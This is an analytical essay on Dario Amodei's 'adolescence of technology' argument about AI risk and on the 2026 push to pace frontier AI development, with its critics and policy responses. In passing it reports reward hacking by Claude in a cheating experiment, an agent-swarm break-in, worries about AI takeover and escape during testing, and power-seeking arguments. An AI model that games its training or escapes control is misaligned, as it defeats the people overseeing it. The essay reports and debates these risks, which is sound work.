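He gives no probability for any of the other dangers either, and says that nothing in the essay is meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summed up the essay as a warning of an imminent "real danger" that superhuman AI will cause civilisation-level damage unless people intervene quickly and wisely. Without a figure, readers cannot tell whether Amodei's estimate is closer to the superforecasters' 1 per cent or to Ord's one in six.

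Many of the harms Amodei describes would not be existential catastrophes. Humanity could recover from mass unemployment, or from an attack that killed millions. A takeover by AI or a permanent world dictatorship would qualify, and so might "mirror life", bacteria built from mirror-image molecules that existing organisms might be unable to digest. He has shown that AI brings serious new dangers, but he has shown much less about how likely the worst of them are.

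Some readers think Amodei understates the risks. Pessimists have long argued that a system trained to achieve many different goals will learn to seek power, because power helps with nearly all of them. Amodei replies that they assume AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, whereas real models have a mix of humanlike traits picked up from human writing. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *on the adolescence of technology* objects that this is a "carefully argued conclusion", not a hidden assumption. The two sides disagree partly because Amodei draws his evidence from present models, while his critics are predicting how far more capable ones will behave. Amodei is worried even if the pessimists' argument is wrong, because he thinks that intelligent, persistent and poorly controlled systems are dangerous whatever their motives.

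### Whether the danger ends

Amodei assumes premise 2, that the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. He writes of "a hugely better world on the other side", and imagines intelligent machines as the "hardest and final challenge" that a species meets. He gives no reason why this challenge should be the last. His earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), doesn't give one either, because it describes a civilisation that has already dealt with the risks.

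Much of what he says elsewhere suggests that the danger will last. He expects AI to keep lowering the barrier to destruction without countermeasures. In biology, he thinks attackers have a natural advantage because germs spread by themselves, while vaccination has to be organised, and he calls it only "conceivable" that technology will reverse this. Filters that block dangerous answers protect the public only if every company keeps them, and each company can save money by dropping them. Export controls would delay China for a few years at most, because it will learn to make its own advanced chips. People would have to maintain or replace nearly all of these protections for as long as the technology exists.

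The closest Amodei comes to an argument is his hope that trustworthy AI will help solve the later problems, though he immediately says this is not guaranteed. He was more confident by November, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that well-directed AI is likely to be among the best defences against careless or malicious AI, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". But in January he had given two good reasons to doubt this defence. AI companies train their systems in similar ways, so the defending systems might all fail at once, and some attacks may be much easier to launch than to stop. Even very small risks would add up if companies kept releasing new models.

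Amodei's policy advice does not depend on premise 2. A law that makes companies report dangerous behaviour is worth having if it prevents a disaster in 2028, even if another danger appears in 2128. He never claims that reducing the risk has astronomical value, so he doesn't need to assume that a safe future would last millions of years. He does need premise 2 to describe the danger as a temporary period with safety after it.

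### How long it lasts, and whether it is inevitable

Nearly all his evidence for premise 3, that the dangerous period is short, concerns when it will begin. AI systems have improved smoothly for a decade as companies have trained them with more computing power. Some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand almost all their coding to AI, which speeds up work on the next generation of AI. He concludes that if the trend continues, which he admits is uncertain, AI "cannot possibly" take more than a few years to surpass people at essentially everything. His window of one to two years runs until January 2028, so it is too early to say whether he was right.

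Even a perfect forecast of when powerful AI will arrive would not show when the danger will pass. Amodei expects many of the social effects to come a few years after the technology. Home-made plagues and automated tyranny would become possible at that point, and he does not say when they would stop being possible.

He also calls the passage "inevitable", meaning that AI will arrive. He rejects the belief that it will inevitably destroy us as false and self-fulfilling. He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple and the technology is worth trillions of dollars a year, so if one company stopped, others would continue, and if every democracy stopped, autocracies would. He therefore considers it "fundamentally untenable" to stop the technology or even slow it substantially.

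This is a strong argument that no single company can stop AI, but a weaker one that nobody can. The recipe may be simple, but it requires advanced chips, which Amodei himself calls the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI and wants to deny to China. If the United States can slow a rival by withholding chips and slow its own companies by law, it already has much of the enforcement mechanism he says is missing. He could fairly reply that American politicians do not want to use it that way, but then the obstacle would be political will, which can change much faster than technology. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject such determinism more broadly and emphasise the role of institutions in shaping AI's effect on society.

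### Whether the odds are good

Amodei defends premise 4, that what people do now can change the odds, better than the other premises. He offers remedies for every danger on his list and can sometimes give evidence that one works. After the cheating experiment, researchers told Claude that it was welcome to cheat because this would help them understand the training environments, and the wider misbehaviour stopped. Researchers can also identify tens of millions of "features" inside Claude that correspond to recognisable concepts, and can alter some of them to change its behaviour. Both examples concern present models, but they show that developers' choices matter.

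His claim that "our odds are good" is less well supported. It applies only if people act "decisively and carefully", and he complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even modest proposals. Suppose that humanity has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe if it acts carefully and a 70 per cent chance if it doesn't. If there is a 40 per cent chance that it acts carefully, its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80 per cent. Few people would call a one-in-five chance of catastrophe good odds, and it would be worse than Ord's estimate.

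Amodei is encouraged by the thousands of researchers working on the problem, companies that accept some commercial costs, new state laws and public concern. These are reasons to think the odds have improved. He also writes that humanity tends to find the strength it needs, "seemingly at the last minute". A contributor to *on the adolescence of technology* compares this strategy to relying on Inspector Clouseau or Buffy the Vampire Slayer. The joke has some force because humanity has faced few crises that could have ended it, and nobody would have been left to write about a failure.

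### What adulthood would be like

For premise 5, that the future is worth reaching, Amodei relies on *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes cures for disease, rapid growth and the spread of peace. He is less optimistic in the January essay, where he worries that people might become addicted to AI, or let it direct them moment by moment into a pleasant life without freedom. He also worries that attempts to make people smarter could leave them unstable or hungry for power.

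In *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) argues that the promised adulthood would not be human. Torres considers the talk of curing diseases to be marketing, and the real goal to be replacing the human condition with a supposedly superior posthuman one. As evidence, Torres quotes a passage from *Machines of Loving Grace* in which Amodei expects people to gain full control over weight, appearance, reproduction and other biological processes. Amodei calls this "biological freedom". Torres considers that term a less strange-sounding name for "morphological freedom", the right to radically transform oneself, which an earlier group of transhumanists claimed.

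The passage does not show a hidden plan. Amodei published it openly, and letting people change their own bodies is different from replacing humanity. In January he also listed digital copies of human minds and radical changes to human biology among the things that could go very wrong. But he wrote that such copies might one day help humanity "transcend its physical limitations", which many people would not regard as growing up. If most of the population became posthuman, the rest might find it hard to refuse to do the same. Torres is right that people who all want to survive this period could still disagree completely about what should follow it.

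### Testing the metaphor

Unlike teenagers, civilisations have no known timetable for growing up. Amodei imagines, as Sagan did, the same story playing out on thousands of worlds, but we can't learn from imagined worlds how often it ends well. He argues that humanity will come through only if it makes an unusual effort, whereas the best advice for an actual adolescent might be to avoid serious accidents and wait.

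Parents also know roughly what an adult is, because they are adults. The dispute between Amodei and Torres shows that we have no such knowledge of a mature civilisation.

An adolescent is also a single person, and Amodei writes as though humanity were one, saying that survival depends on "our character and our determination as a species". Yet much of the essay is about rivalry between China and the democracies, between governments and citizens, and between AI companies. Humanity may look immature because sensible people can't trust one another. If so, giving them a way to check one another's promises would help more than teaching each of them to be wiser.

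It isn't clear who the adolescent is. The title refers to technology, while the text asks whether humanity's institutions are mature enough. Elsewhere Amodei compares training Claude to raising a child, and says that the document setting out its values feels like "a letter from a deceased parent sealed until adulthood". The "country of geniuses" metaphor instead makes AI a foreign power. If humanity is the adolescent, AI is part of its own growing strength, whereas a foreign power could be an enemy.

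Finally, most adolescents have elders who have been through adolescence themselves. Amodei knows that humanity has none and wishes we had "the aliens' answer". The nearest substitutes are people who have managed other dangerous technologies, and their experience covers only parts of the problem.

A defender can give up most of the comparison and keep its central claim, that power can grow faster than the ability to control it. That claim does not depend on a timetable, elders or a single growing mind, and evidence can count for or against it. The defender can also still hold that it may be right to learn to handle a new power rather than renounce it forever, though neither idea implies that the learning will succeed.

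### Whether institutions are growing up

The weakest part of the metaphor may be its assumption that humanity is maturing. Gabe and Shimi (2026), in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, argue that society is losing its ability to absorb new inventions. On their account, an invention first causes a shock, because people find destructive uses more easily than constructive ones. Laws, customs and treaties then gradually bring the harm under control. Nuclear technology was used in a bomb about a decade before it supplied civilian electricity, but no one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

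Gabe and Shimi think this process is failing because inventions arrive faster while institutions have become weaker and more rigid. A simple calculation shows how much the speed could matter. Suppose every invention adds one unit of danger and institutions remove half of the remaining danger every ten years. The danger then lasts as long as inventions keep coming. With one invention a decade, it never rises above two units. With one a year, it climbs towards 15, or towards 29 if institutions also take twice as long to respond.

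Gabe and Shimi's evidence is less convincing than their model. They use thermodynamics to explain why destruction has the advantage, since breaking an egg takes less energy than making one, but we can't infer from physics whether a virus will be harder to design than a vaccine. The long peace between nuclear powers may be partly due to luck as well as treaties. Social media and junk food, their examples of recent failure, have harmed many people without threatening civilisation. AI might also speed up institutions, for instance by helping inspectors check for violations. They nevertheless conclude that human extinction is the default result if AI development continues as it has.

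Amodei shares their concern about speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published after the January one and before the autumn, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. If that comparison is fair, slowing the technology down is one of the few ways to let the institutions catch up.

### From "untenable" to "an extra year or two"

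Employees of the AI companies proposed that idea in July 2026, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, report that more than 1,300 people signed it, from every leading American AI company. The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support from their official accounts.

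The letter called for the option to slow the automation of AI research, but not for a slowdown yet. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, say the letter implies three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously dangerous, and that having the option to slow it down is a good response. They remain uncertain about the danger, but recommend preparing now with measures that would do little harm if it proved exaggerated.

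Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He said he had changed his mind because AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

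He still thought the pause some people had proposed in 2023 would have made little sense, because learning about dangerous AI from the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Present models are capable enough to teach researchers a great deal, so he believed "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. If the goal is humanity's survival and the risk is now 10 per cent, the break-even rule would justify a two-year delay that lowered the risk below about 9.8 per cent. If only people alive today count, the delay would have to lower the risk to about 5.5 per cent, on Bostrom's assumptions. A great reduction would pass either test, though Amodei gives no figures for the risk or the reduction.

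The plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same ongoing access as employees, an arrangement banking supervisors sometimes have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and to prevent the theft of American models.

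The change was real but smaller than the headlines suggested. In January he had already proposed using export controls to gain a few years in which democracies could build AI more carefully, and had said that stronger evidence of danger would justify stronger action. He changed his view when that evidence came. But the rivalry he had cited in January was still there in September, which suggests he had been too sure that it made a substantial slowdown untenable.

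### How companies and governments responded

The heads of rival companies quickly agreed. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit independent evaluators, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by outsiders, but not the risk of systems escaping during testing.

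Governments were less welcoming. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Chinese critics called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. The complaint is understandable, since Amodei was asking China to cooperate on safety while urging others to deny it chips. But by the end of September, the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and issued a voluntary accord with leading companies that favoured outside scrutiny.

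Good intentions may not be enough to slow a competitive industry, because a company that waits may lose customers, investors and researchers to one that doesn't. Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks because its Astra model was so good at hacking. Outside testers then said they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

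On 30 November Amodei therefore called for legislation and proposed five principles: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and a general power to pace development. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but described the present as the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the speed limit would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day wait, with an exemption for safety work. It had also put new frontier releases on hold and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

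These delays are short compared with the year or two he wanted in September. If each generation of models adds one waiting period, gaining a year would take four generations at 90 days, six at 60 days and 26 at 14 days. Even a short wait could be valuable if it gave researchers time to find a fault before the model passed it on to its successors. But Amodei also says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead can't cover a delay of one or two years, so the United States would have to extend it through export controls or persuade China to slow down too.

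Critics objected to the proposal for opposite reasons. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei had explained how to align AI but not the officials who would control it, and that large companies would end up writing the rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that safety experts thought the plan too weak to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

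The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but doubts that the evaluators are getting the full access companies promised. He also complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely, so it matters a great deal what would persuade him. Mowshowitz would also like him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every country and company joined it. If he would, his objection to a pause is that rivals would cheat, which better inspections could address. If he would not, he must believe that building powerful AI is worth the remaining risk, and he would have to say how large he thinks that risk is.
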